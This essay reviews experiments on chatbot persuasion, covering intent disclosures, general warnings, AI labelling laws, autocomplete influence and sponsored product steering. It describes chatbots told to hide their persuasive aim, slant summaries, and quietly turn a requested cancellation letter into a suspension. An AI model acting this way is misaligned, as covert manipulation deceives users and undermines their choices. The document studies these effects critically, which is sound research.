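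The most likely reason is that the label gave people no new information. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants whom they had talked to, 98 to 99 percent of every group said it was an AI chatbot, including the group that had seen no label. Nearly 30 percent of that group falsely remembered seeing one. The experiment therefore shows that a label doesn't help people who already know they are talking to an AI, but it provides little evidence about people who believe a chatbot is human.

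The researchers chose the 60 policies because a chatbot had moved opinions on them in an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, so a shift of 12.6 points is probably larger than usual. The disclosure's effect was similar for the half of the policies on which opinions were easier to move and the half on which they were harder to move. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 policies. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because only about 25 people discussed each policy and the statistical method pulls such noisy estimates toward the overall average.

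People who knew the chatbot's purpose also reported more counterarguing than those who saw only the label (by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale), were more aware that their partner had tried to persuade them (by 0.71) and found the conversation more manipulative (by 0.62). They felt about 5 points colder toward the chatbot on a 100-point scale. Anger stayed very low in every group and did not rise significantly. Because irritation is a typical sign of reactance, these results fit counterarguing better than reactance.

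The chats are consistent with this. Among participants who knew the purpose, 15.5 percent used a phrase of open disagreement such as "not convinced", compared with about 7 percent in each of the other groups. Those who knew the purpose also wrote slightly more messages, but the difference was much too small to explain why their rate of open disagreement was about twice as high.

### A warning about AI in general

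An intent disclosure requires someone to admit what a particular chatbot is for, but an outside body such as a school or regulator could give a general warning without knowing anything about the chatbot. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In four or five sentences, it explained that large language models can sound confident but are not always accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasize one side of an issue.

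In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome was an average of four ratings and a choice between two charities with opposing aims, one of which would receive a donation. The warning lowered the chatbot's effect on this average by 1.8 points out of 100 (0.7 to 2.9).

In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. Some saw only the general warning, while others saw it followed by a specific warning that this AI had instructions to make them agree (or disagree) with the proposition. The general warning alone reduced the shift in opinion by 3.2 points (−0.04 to 6.5), just short of significance, and the two together reduced it by 3.5 points (0.1 to 6.9).

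Orchinik and Rand combined all the comparisons and estimate that warnings reduced attitude change by 48 percent (37 to 60). They calculated a percentage reduction for each topic or style of argument and pooled those percentages. When they pooled the differences in points instead, the reduction was 2.1 points, and the average shift without a warning was 8.4 points. Dividing the first by the second gives a reduction of about a quarter. Neither figure is wrong, since the two calculations weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain (0.5 to 16.3). But "about half" is less secure than the narrow interval suggests.

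The study's design could also make the warnings look less effective than they were. The chatbot argued against each participant's initial view, except that the researchers chose the side at random for people near the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the next time anyway, so part of the shift was probably not persuasion. If so, the warnings removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the percentages indicate.

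### What each statement told people

| What the user learned | AI label | Intent disclosure, with AI label | General warning | General warning plus specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested by | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Orchinik and Rand | Orchinik and Rand |
| AI systems may have instructions to persuade | No | Implied | Yes | Yes |
| This chatbot has such instructions | No | Yes | No | Yes |
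| Which side it will take | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The wording of its instructions | No | Yes | No | No |
| It will hide its aim | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI may present information selectively | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Effect on attitude change | Practically none | About half | Close to half | About half |

The two papers studied different countries, topics and chatbots, so small differences between their effects aren't meaningful. More notably, people seem to need some mention of persuasion, but not necessarily the details.

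These results don't show that the details are worthless. Orchinik and Rand found no significant difference between their general and specific warnings, but they did not run an equivalence test. By a rough calculation from their reported results, the specific warning could plausibly have been about 3 points better or worse than the general one, a difference as large as the general warning's own effect. The group with the specific warning also read the general one first, so the experiment can't show how a specific statement works alone.

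Participants may also have easily inferred that the general warning applied to the chatbot they were talking to. They read that people can prompt AI to persuade, and moments later a chatbot argued against their view on immigration or gun sales. Someone who reads the same warning when signing up for an AI assistant, and a month later asks it which phone to buy, gets no such hint. The warning could then fail, as general reminders of persuasion tactics did with Campbell and Kirmani's busy shoppers.

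The general warning did not significantly lower people's trust in AI. Trust fell by an estimated 0.8 points out of 100, although the data would also fit a drop of 2.3. Orchinik and Rand infer that the warning protected people from political persuasion without making them distrust AI in general. The "inoculation" against a misleading AI-written article lowered trust but did not reduce the article's influence. The results may differ because Orchinik and Rand's warning told people to look for a one-sided selection of facts, but this is only a guess, since the studies differ in many other ways.

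### Reported attitudes and real resistance

Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the disclosures and warnings caused the smaller shifts, but it is less clear how much of the difference is resistance. In both papers, participants rated their own attitudes right after the conversation, and someone who has just read that a chatbot is trying to change their opinion may not want to admit that it succeeded. Wood and Quinn found that people adjust their stated views to avoid looking gullible, so some of the missing 7 points in the British experiment could be embarrassment. A follow-up some weeks later would help settle this, as would more choices like Orchinik and Rand's donation, where an answer has consequences.

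The evidence that people resisted by arguing back has a similar weakness. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about counterarguing only after participants had restated their attitudes, and they acknowledge that they can't establish the chain of cause and effect. A person who notices that their opinion has hardly moved may conclude that they argued back. The questions about persuasion knowledge also partly tested memory, because the card had told people that the chatbot would try to influence them.

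People who saw no disclosure averaged about 4.6 out of 7 on the persuasion knowledge questions, which is above the midpoint. Many of them agreed afterward that the chatbot had been trying to influence them, yet the group had moved by nearly 13 points. Either they realized this only when the researchers asked, or a vague sense of being persuaded gives little protection. An explicit statement before the conversation may help mainly because it comes early and leaves no doubt.

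The British disclosure also combined the purpose, the method, the chatbot's instructions and the fact that the chatbot would conceal its aim, and nobody knows how much each contributed. The concealment could matter a great deal, since people may have resisted because they thought the chatbot's operator was being underhand. A campaign that told its chatbot to be open about its aim would have no such instructions to disclose, and might lose less influence. But concealment is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Orchinik and Rand's warnings did not mention it and still had an effect.

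In some ways, conditions outside an experiment would be less favorable to a disclosure. Participants had to keep the card on screen for at least 10 seconds, but only 79 percent of those who saw the intent disclosure correctly remembered it at the end. If the disclosure affected only those who remembered it, its effect on them was about 8.6 points. People who click past a notice within a second, as many do with cookie requests, would get little from it. Users would also see the notice repeatedly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect may weaken as users get used to it, and neither paper tested anyone twice.

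In another respect, the experiments may understate the effect of a disclosure. Participants in the British study had to complete two rounds of chat before moving on, and those in the American studies had to complete at least three. Few people quit when they saw the British disclosure, and those who stayed talked slightly longer than the group that saw no disclosure, so leaving early does not explain the smaller shift. But they were paid to finish, while a voter who reads such a notice from a campaign can close the window.

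People who do stay in the conversation are still influenced a good deal. Participants who had read the chatbot's instructions moved 6.3 points toward its position. The study had no comparison group that skipped the conversation, so part of this shift may come from answering the same questions twice or from guessing what the researchers wanted. Even so, the result agrees with Wood and Quinn's older finding that warnings weaken a message's effect without canceling it.

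### When the arguments are true

A warning that protects people from misleading arguments may also make them resist good ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used AI models with web search to fact-check 12,681 claims their chatbot had made, and the models rated 95.7 percent of them as accurate. When the disclosure halved the chatbot's influence, people were therefore mostly discounting true information.

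This was not necessarily a mistake. A chatbot that argues for a new motorway can correctly list shorter journeys, new jobs and fewer accidents, and leave out the cost. A reader who knows it was instructed to argue for the motorway has good reason to suspect that something is missing. How far they should hold back depends on what the chatbot left out. The experiment did not measure this, so we can't tell whether cutting the effect in half was too much or too little.

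The problem is more serious when the evidence is mostly on one side. A health service might set up a chatbot to correct false beliefs about vaccines, and an honest intent disclosure would have to state that it aims to change people's minds. If the disclosure halved this chatbot's effect too, more people would keep false beliefs. Orchinik and Rand tested their warning on political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they note that the results might differ for beliefs about facts, such as conspiracy theories. An ideal warning would lead people to resist weak arguments and accept strong ones. Testing for this would require an experiment with both kinds of argument, which neither paper included.

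### How people judge a campaign that admits to persuading

Disclosure can also reduce goodwill toward the organization behind a chatbot. In the British experiment, people who learned the chatbot's purpose found the campaign's methods less acceptable and were more supportive of holding it to account. The AI label alone had no such effect.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, looked at these judgments more closely, with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Participants named a political issue they cared about and then only imagined being contacted by a campaign on the other side, through either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. The campaigner or chatbot either just shared information and answered questions or tried to change the participant's opinion.

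Participants saw openly persuasive outreach as much more of a threat to their freedom of choice (by 0.87 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.79 in Britain). They also found it less acceptable, by half a point or slightly more, and thought worse of the organization responsible. Using a chatbot instead of a person reduced acceptability about as much as the persuasive aim did and harmed the organization's reputation more, but added much less to the sense of threat (0.19 and 0.27 points). People seem to dislike persuasion because it puts pressure on them, and chatbots in politics because they think a human should do the job.

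The penalties for using a chatbot and for trying to persuade did not reinforce each other, contrary to Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's prediction. In the United States, the two penalties added up. In Britain, using a chatbot did less additional harm on four of the six measures when the outreach was already meant to persuade. The additional harm from using AI was therefore often greatest for campaigns that only wanted to inform.

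Reactance appears more clearly here than in the live conversations, where anger hardly rose. The wording may explain some of the difference. The persuasive version mentioned "persuasion techniques" and said that the campaigner or chatbot would adapt its arguments to the participant's concerns, which sounds more sinister than a plain statement of purpose. Participants were also thinking about an issue they cared about and a campaign they opposed. They only imagined the contact, and a real chatbot that politely offers facts may be harder to resent.

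The experiment also provides some evidence on whether a disclosure would make people avoid a chatbot. Participants reported nearly the same interest in taking part with a chatbot as with a human. A persuasive aim lowered interest by only about 0.2 points, and the difference was significant only in Britain. However, interest was low to begin with, and participants said that if campaigns commonly used persuasive or AI outreach, they would be more likely to avoid them. These answers about an imagined invitation are weak evidence either way, and nobody has yet measured how many people would avoid a real chatbot after being told its purpose.

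### What the law requires users to be told

The best-known legal duty is in Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, Article 50 began to apply on August 2, 2026, a few days after they finished collecting their data. The duty does not apply where the use of AI is already obvious to a reasonably attentive person. Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment recognized the chatbot without a label, so this exception could cover many ordinary chatbots.

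California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is narrower and covers only companion chatbots, which offer users something like an ongoing social relationship. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, operators must give a clear notice that it is not one. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break.

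The EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, goes further by requiring political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsor. If the advertiser used personal data to decide who sees an advertisement, recipients must also be told the main criteria and logic used to select them.

| Law | What it covers | What people learn | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|
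| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | AI systems that interact directly with people | That they are dealing with an AI | AI label |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | That the chatbot is not human | AI label |
| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Political advertisements | That it is political advertising, who sponsors it, and how targeting worked | Sponsor, and purpose in broad terms |

None of these rules requires an operator to tell users which position a chatbot has been instructed to argue for. The two that deal with chatbots require the kind of statement that had almost no effect on persuasion in the British experiment, so they give little reason to expect that users will be harder to influence. They are not pointless, though, since people may have a right to know whether they are talking to a machine even if knowing doesn't change their minds.

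Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the advertising regulation does not govern AI chatbots, but they think it is a better model for rules on persuasive AI than content labels are. They suggest keeping the AI label and adding a statement of intent and instructions. Because the statement's honesty depends on the company that writes it, they want it to be binding and open to audit. Even then, the rule would cover only aims that someone has written down. A chatbot can also slant its answers because of how its developers trained it, and there may then be no instruction to disclose.

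## Why a helpful assistant is seldom seen as a persuader

When nobody discloses a chatbot's aim, users have to notice its influence themselves. This may be especially hard with an assistant, because they came to it for help. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarize the debate over rent control is thinking about rent control and has no obvious reason to wonder what anyone gains from the summary.

The hypothesis is that people who see a system as a helper don't look for a motive behind its answers, so they don't use their persuasion knowledge and the system influences them more. Researchers can test its two parts separately. Presenting the same system as a helper should make people less suspicious of it, and this lower suspicion should explain why it changes their minds more. The hypothesis follows naturally from Campbell and Kirmani's work on busy shoppers. It can hold even if people don't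 believe everything an assistant tells them, because a user may check every fact in the summary of the rent debate and still never ask why it contains those facts and not others.

There is decent evidence that people often fail to see an assistant as a persuader, but much weaker evidence that its helpful role is the reason.

### Who the persuasion agent is

The persuasion agent is whoever the target holds responsible for a persuasion attempt. In a shop, this is usually the salesperson. But suppose an AI assistant on a bank's website recommends the bank's own savings account and doesn't mention better ones elsewhere. The bank may have instructed it to do this, or a sponsor may have paid for the recommendation. The developer may have trained the model to favor whichever business deploys it. The slant may also have emerged in training without anyone wanting it.

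A customer who suspects the bank can compare its rates with those of other banks, and one who suspects the developer can try another company's model. A customer who sees the assistant only as a machine that sometimes makes mistakes will probably check whether the interest rate is correct and, because it is, find nothing wrong.

Some researchers treat the AI itself as the agent. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (2026) proposes a model of persuasion in which a chatbot or robot draws on knowledge of itself, the user and the context. The model is conceptual and still needs testing, but it is a reasonable description of what the system does. It does not establish whom users hold responsible, which is what matters for their persuasion knowledge.

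Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, asked 34 regular chatbot users who was to blame for manipulative chatbot behavior in eleven short scenarios. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counselor, 22 participants blamed the company, 8 the model, 2 the user and 2 nobody. When a chatbot gave a list of apparently invented academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six participants blamed the user for being taken in by flattery. One participant said, "I don't know who to blame". According to Shi and colleagues, people overwhelmingly blame the company for similar tricks in the design of ordinary websites.

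Some participants also thought that disclaimers, such as a notice that the system may give wrong answers, put the company in a "grey area". Such a notice might therefore make users more careful about errors but also make it harder for them to hold anyone responsible for slanted answers.

If users can't name an agent, they can't ask what the agent wants. They can still distrust the answer, but they would probably question only its accuracy. This is an inference from the model, and Shi and colleagues' interviews don't test it. Participants assigned blame only after discussing manipulation with a researcher, so their answers show little about whom, if anyone, they think of during an ordinary conversation.

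### What people assume about an AI's motives

Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek (2025) ran four studies, with 2,061 participants, on how people respond to arguments against their own views. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes the design. A supporter of vaccination, for example, read a case against it. The researchers prepared the messages in advance, so the text was the same for everyone, but told some participants that people had written it and others that AI had.

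In the first two studies, participants were more receptive to the opposing arguments when they believed AI had produced them. In the third, they were more willing to share the arguments and look for more information about them. In the fourth, they felt less animosity toward the other side. Participants considered the AI less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than a human source. Tormala thinks all these beliefs made people more willing to engage.

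An AI label may therefore stop readers from assuming a motive that they would assume in a human opponent, whom they tend to expect to be partisan and out to win. This is compatible with the finding that labels make headlines and articles seem less accurate, because a reader can doubt that an AI gets its facts right and still believe that it has no reason to mislead anyone.

The studies mostly measured openness to the arguments, and the evidence that the AI source also changed attitudes is only preliminary. Gallegos and colleagues found no such advantage for an AI label, though they used topics on which few people have firm views and compared the AI with a human expert. It is also unclear whether people find an AI unusually innocent or a human opponent unusually suspect, since either would produce the same difference. The studies support the idea that people attribute few motives to AI, but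 they don't show what happens when an AI is helping someone, because participants had not asked it for anything.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that people who saw an AI summary of a debated issue in their search results reported attitudes closer to the summary's position than people who saw none. The shift was larger when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle. A summary looks like everyday help, which may be part of why it shifts attitudes. But the experiment didn't test a summary that looked like advocacy, so a prominent paragraph from any source might have had the same effect.

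### What users notice when someone asks them

Shi and colleagues' interviews give the most detail on which behaviors users find manipulative. Participants compared a manipulative and a neutral reply to the same request in each scenario. Of the 34 participants, 31 objected when an assistant answered a question about bedroom lighting with unrequested product recommendations, and 31 objected to a sexual role-play with a 14-year-old. An assistant posing as a counselor drew objections from 29. Many participants also found it intrusive when a chatbot asked intimate questions unprompted or drew personal conclusions from earlier messages.

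Participants often saw nothing manipulative in behaviors that resembled ordinary assistance. Only 19 found anything manipulative in a needlessly long answer to a coding question, and only 17 in lavish praise. Some who had received the information they wanted said "everything was fine". Another participant described a possibly biased suggestion as "objective fact". These responses fit the hypothesis well, since participants either found a normal explanation for the behavior or saw no reason to look for one.

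Experience made some participants more alert. One, who had asked a chatbot for product advice and received what seemed like random Amazon links, was immediately suspicious of the recommendations in the lighting scenario. This is an example of what Friestad and Wright call a "change of meaning."

Recognizing the manipulation usually put people off. Only 1 of the 31 participants who recognized it in the reply with product recommendations preferred that reply. Across all scenarios, participants preferred the manipulative reply in 18 percent of the cases where they recognized the manipulation, often because they found the reply comforting, entertaining or convenient.

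These numbers probably overstate how much people would notice on their own. The recruitment advertisement did not mention manipulation, but the interviewer asked about it in every scenario, and participants had a neutral reply for comparison. If they saw nothing wrong, the interviewer explained the tactic, which may have made them more watchful in later scenarios. In a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), only 9.5 percent of participants detected the bias when the chatbot had instructions to hide its persuasive intent.

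The overall recognition rate is also uncertain. Shi and colleagues report that participants recognized the manipulation in 310 of 374 comparisons (83 percent). They also report that participants recognized about 7.5 of the eleven tactics on average (68 percent). The lower figure fits the counts for individual scenarios better. Even if every scenario without a count given here had matched the highest count, the total would be only 297, below the reported 310.

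Failing to notice a behavior does not always show a lack of persuasion knowledge. The least noticed behavior was a chatbot's use of text from a paywalled article, which 15 participants flagged. That use may be unfair to the publisher, but it is hardly an attempt to influence the user. A long answer can also be an honest attempt to be thorough. The participants were all under 30 and used chatbots regularly, and many studied computing or design, so other groups may notice different behaviors.

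### How earlier conversations affect trust in later ones

People use the same assistant repeatedly, so they might learn from experience when to be wary of it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with American students. The students answered 30 reasoning questions, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

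In the first experiment, the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The assistant's record then mattered a good deal, as the table shows. About 40 percent of the students would have switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation by chance alone, because the researchers chose questions the students were unsure about.

| The assistant's first four answers | Adopted its fifth answer, with feedback | Adopted its fifth answer, without feedback |
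|---|---|---|
| All correct | 95% | 90% |
| Half correct | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. The two columns come from separate experiments, but a third experiment randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not and found the same pattern. This time the assistant argued against a correct answer that students had given confidently. With feedback, it persuaded 67 percent of them if it had always been right before and 21 percent if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, which did not differ significantly.

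The students' explanations for the errors are more directly relevant to the hypothesis. At the end of the first experiment, they rated how likely it was that wrong answers were honest mistakes, and how likely it was that the advisor had been instructed to argue for them. For the assistant that had always been wrong, the average ratings out of 7 were 5.7 for honest mistakes and 5.9 for instructions. Jones and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling ignorance from malice.

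But 5.9 is high, well above the 4.2 for the assistant that had always been right. The students did suspect intent after seeing the assistant fail four times in a row, though they suspected incompetence about as much. Without feedback, the assistant's record had no significant effect on how much they suspected intent. A bad record seems to make people consider a motive only if they can see that it is bad. Slanted advice that contains no errors may never produce a failure that people can see. For example, a summary of the rent debate can leave out half the arguments and still contain only true statements.

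The experiment did not test helpful framing, because every group talked to an "advisor" and read that it might not always be correct. The question about instructions may also have suggested a motive that students had not considered during the conversations.

### Writing help

Writing assistance is a more extreme case because the writer receives no separate message to resist. An autocomplete tool suggests an ending for a sentence the writer has begun, and if the writer accepts the suggestion, it becomes part of what they are saying.

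In an early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had configured to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions people expressed in their posts, according to independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterward.

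*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) looked at how this happens. The researchers had 19 people write with a similar assistant, then interviewed them while replaying the session on screen. Suggestions appeared whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. People who had been working out what to say began reading the suggestion instead and asking themselves whether they agreed with it. If they did, or at least saw nothing wrong with it, they often kept it. One writer had planned to focus on the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

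Bhat and colleagues also analyzed 1,291 sessions from the earlier experiment. Writers who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even after accounting for text they had accepted directly. Yet those interviewed felt in control of their writing, since they could reject or delete anything they disliked.

Asking "Do I agree with this?" is a sensible way to catch a false statement but a poor way to notice that an assistant is suggesting only one side. Someone who thinks that social media spreads fake news and also keeps families in touch will agree with a sentence about either. If the assistant suggests only sentences about fake news, the writer will agree with every one and still end up with a one-sided essay.

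Writers may also mistake the assistant's arguments for their own. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) raises this concern about chatbots that argue from a particular set of values without telling the user, but does not establish that users make this mistake. Users who did would see no persuasion agent to be suspicious of, because they would believe they had clarified their own views. Some writers do notice a slant, including one of Bhat and colleagues' participants, who thought the suggestions were "skewed in its agenda".

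### Warnings to writers

Williams-Ceci and colleagues later tested whether warnings protect writers from biased suggestions. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting by felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that people who saw the suggestions moved toward the AI's position, even if they used none of the suggested text. Most did not think the suggestions were biased or notice that their views had changed. The researchers warned some people before they wrote and others afterward, but neither warning helped, according to team member Mor Naaman.

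This result contrasts with the chatbot experiments, in which warnings removed up to about half of the attitude change, possibly because a chatbot arguing for a policy gives a forewarned person something to argue against, whereas an autocomplete suggestion is just half a sentence. The wording of the warning may matter too. Scientific American says the warning was about misinformation, although Naaman recalls telling people that the AI would be biased. People warned about misinformation would look for false statements, which a biased suggestion need not contain.

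Warnings about errors do seem to help when there are errors to find. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested them in a medical task in which some of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Participants were less likely to follow the wrong recommendations when told the AI's risk of error than when told its accuracy, and they also picked up less of its bias. Such warnings are less suited to an essay on the death penalty, where no answer counts as an error.

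Another experiment tested warnings about how AI changes a text. In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political propositions. An AI model then produced its own version of each paragraph from the writer's rating, notes or full text, and the writer could edit it. Writers changed only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own in 63 percent of cases. Readers who didn't know about the AI rated the AI-assisted writers' views as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, an effect most writers had said they did not want.

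The researchers then gave a new group of 669 writers the same task. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up notice before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing a version. Depending on the group, the notice listed unwelcome effects, such as making opinions seem more extreme, welcome ones, such as clearer writing, or both. None of the notices significantly changed how often people edited or preferred the AI paragraphs. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of these effects is an unlikely explanation for writers' preference for the AI paragraphs.

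That conclusion is a little too strong. The notice described what AI tends to do, and a writer could believe it and still think this particular paragraph was fine. Writers may also have noticed the distortion and accepted it for better prose. The study did not test whether writers' own opinions changed, so it is evidence about whether people correct an AI's text, not about whether they resist persuasion.

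Texts written with AI help can influence other people too. In a further study, 7,996 readers moved 1.4 points further toward a paragraph's position when AI had helped write it. They had no reason to consider an AI's motives, because as far as they knew they were reading one person's opinion.

### Influence that looks like following instructions

An assistant can also change what someone does while appearing to carry out their request. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) gave 360 Americans a fictional investment to manage. They first worked with an AI assistant on a letter supporting a startup. Later they decided to withdraw and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. The assistant's scripted replies varied between groups.

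For one group of 60 people, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of canceling it, and didn't point out the change. Forty-five people sent the letter, and eleven of them still said afterward that they wanted to cancel. When asked whether the assistant had tried to change their minds, the group gave an average rating of 2.4 out of 7, close to the 2.6 from people whose assistant had simply written the cancellation letter. The averages were between 3.9 and 4.6 when the assistant openly questioned the decision or asked permission to comment on it.

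The difference in ratings suggests that people recognize persuasion by its form, so they are more likely to see an assistant as a persuader when it argues than when it hands them a finished letter. However, Yang measured final intentions only after people had sent the letter, so it is unclear how many overlooked the change and how many noticed it and were content with it. The investment was also fictional, so little was at stake, and participants could request changes to the letter but couldn't edit it themselves.

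### Evidence against the hypothesis

A helpful manner evidently doesn't suppress persuasion knowledge altogether. People readily see a motive when something points to one, as the reactions to product recommendations and personal questions showed. They also resist more when they have reason to think an AI is partisan. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that chatbots became less persuasive when people were told the chatbots might be politically biased. Participants who received the stronger version of this message also rated the chatbot as less persuasive (d = −0.31) and were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20), but their general trust in AI chatbots fell only slightly (d = −0.10).

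People who notice influence also do not always resist it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI that adapted to the user changed people's decisions without detectably changing most of their ratings of it. The exception was that people felt more influenced when the AI used information about their situation. They apparently noticed the influence but did not hold it against the AI, perhaps because they saw it as good advice rather than persuasion.

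A more serious problem is that people can be easy to persuade even when the chatbot isn't presented as their helper. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot openly represented a campaign, yet participants who received no intent disclosure moved by about 13 points. Its facts and arguments may have convinced them. An assistant's success at persuading people is therefore not by itself evidence that its helpful role made them less wary.

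### How to test the effect of helpful framing

The studies above don't show that the assistant's helpful role matters, because they varied other things. An experiment testing this would have to vary only that role.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Source, framing or neither |
|---|---|---|
| Lu, Tormala and Duhachek | Whether people thought AI or humans had written a message | Source |
| *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs* | Whether people learned that the AI might be biased | What people knew about the source |
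| Jones and colleagues, first three experiments | The advisor's record, feedback, and conversation or bare hint | Neither |
| Shi and colleagues | Whether a reply contained a manipulative tactic | Neither |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Whether people had a writing assistant, and its slant | Neither |
| Röttger and colleagues, warning study | The notice about AI's effects on writing | Neither |
| Yang | How the assistant responded to an instruction | Neither |

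*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) comes closer to testing whether seeming helpful lowers suspicion. Participants consulted an assistant before deciding whether to accept an expert-recommended budget in a fictional scenario. The assistant could present arguments against the experts but had instructions not to recommend anything or openly disagree with them. The researchers varied whether it was warm, with greetings, praise and emojis, and whether it tailored its explanations to the user's background. Warmth and tailoring both make an assistant seem more helpful, but they also change the text people read, so any effect could come from clearer explanations rather than lower suspicion.

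A cleaner experiment would give two groups the same slanted answers and tell both groups that the answers came from an AI. One group would read that the system is an assistant for the user, and the other that it is a program that generates text about policy. Neither description would mention who runs the system or why, since including those details would turn the comparison into a test of disclosure. Both groups would have the same task, because a busier group might be less suspicious for that reason alone. A third group would receive balanced answers, to measure how much the slant changed attitudes.

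Half of each group would also receive an intent disclosure. If helpful framing works by keeping people from looking for a motive, stating the motive should remove most of the framing's advantage. The hypothesis would be supported if, for example, slanted answers moved people by 10 points when they came from an "assistant" and by 7 when they came from a "program", but by only 5 in both cases with disclosure. If the 3-point gap remained with disclosure, the assistant's advantage would more likely come from something else, such as greater confidence in its competence.

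The researchers would also need to measure suspicion without creating it. Before mentioning persuasion, they could ask people to write down whatever went through their minds and then count the thoughts about motives, as Campbell and Kirmani did.

Based on a rough calculation from the precision of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results, the experiment would need about 700 people per group to reliably detect a 3-point difference between the two descriptions. Testing whether disclosure closes a gap of that size would take about 1,400 people in each of the four main groups, or nearly four times as many people in total as the British experiment had.

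## Product promotion inside an assistant's advice

In a large shopping experiment from 2026, most people did not notice that a chatbot was steering them, and more than half chose a promoted product even after a warning. This is surprising because most adults have had years of practice with advertisements and salespeople, which should make product promotion by an assistant easier to recognize than a slanted summary of a policy debate.

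### Recognizing sponsored content

Sponsored content is advertising that looks like the material around it, such as a celebrity's paid post in a social media feed. The usual remedy is to label it. Boerman, Willemsen and Van Der Aa (2017), in *This Post Is Sponsored*, tested Facebook posts from either a brand or a celebrity endorser, with or without the word "Sponsored". The label affected people's use of persuasion knowledge only when the post came from the celebrity, likely because people already take a brand's own post for advertising. Those who recognized the celebrity's post as advertising trusted it less and were less inclined to share it.

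Disclosure labels can only help people who notice them, and many people don't. Boerman and Van Reijmersdal reviewed 21 studies in *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising* and found that awareness of such disclosures was rather low. People who were aware of them did use their persuasion knowledge, but the evidence on brand attitudes and purchase intentions was inconclusive. A later meta-analysis of 61 papers, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020), found a clearer effect, with disclosure making people think less of the brand on average.

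Labels work best for advertisements that are separate from the content around them. Someone who sees a labeled box above search results knows which words the advertiser paid for. They can scroll past the box or compare it with the unpaid results below.

An assistant's advice has no boundary between promotion and recommendation, because the same model chooses the products, describes them and answers questions about them. It can help a sponsor by praising the sponsor's product, describing a rival's with less enthusiasm, or leaving the rival out. A label on the sponsored product marks only the praise. To discount the rest, the user would have to know what the assistant would have recommended without a sponsor.

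### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick a book from a catalog of 5,495 real titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored, so on average they suited readers as well as the other books did.

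One group used an ordinary search page, while four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or the Chinese models DeepSeek v3.2 or Qwen3 235b. For each request, the chatbot retrieved the five closest matches, one of them sponsored, and showed them in a row the reader could swipe through.

| Group | How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book |
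|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Top two of the ten results on each page, with no label | 22.4% |
| Chat placement | First in the row, with a neutral description | 26.8% |
| Chat persuasion | The model had instructions to steer readers strongly and never admit it | 61.2% |
| Persuasion with disclosure | Similar instructions to persuade, but with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
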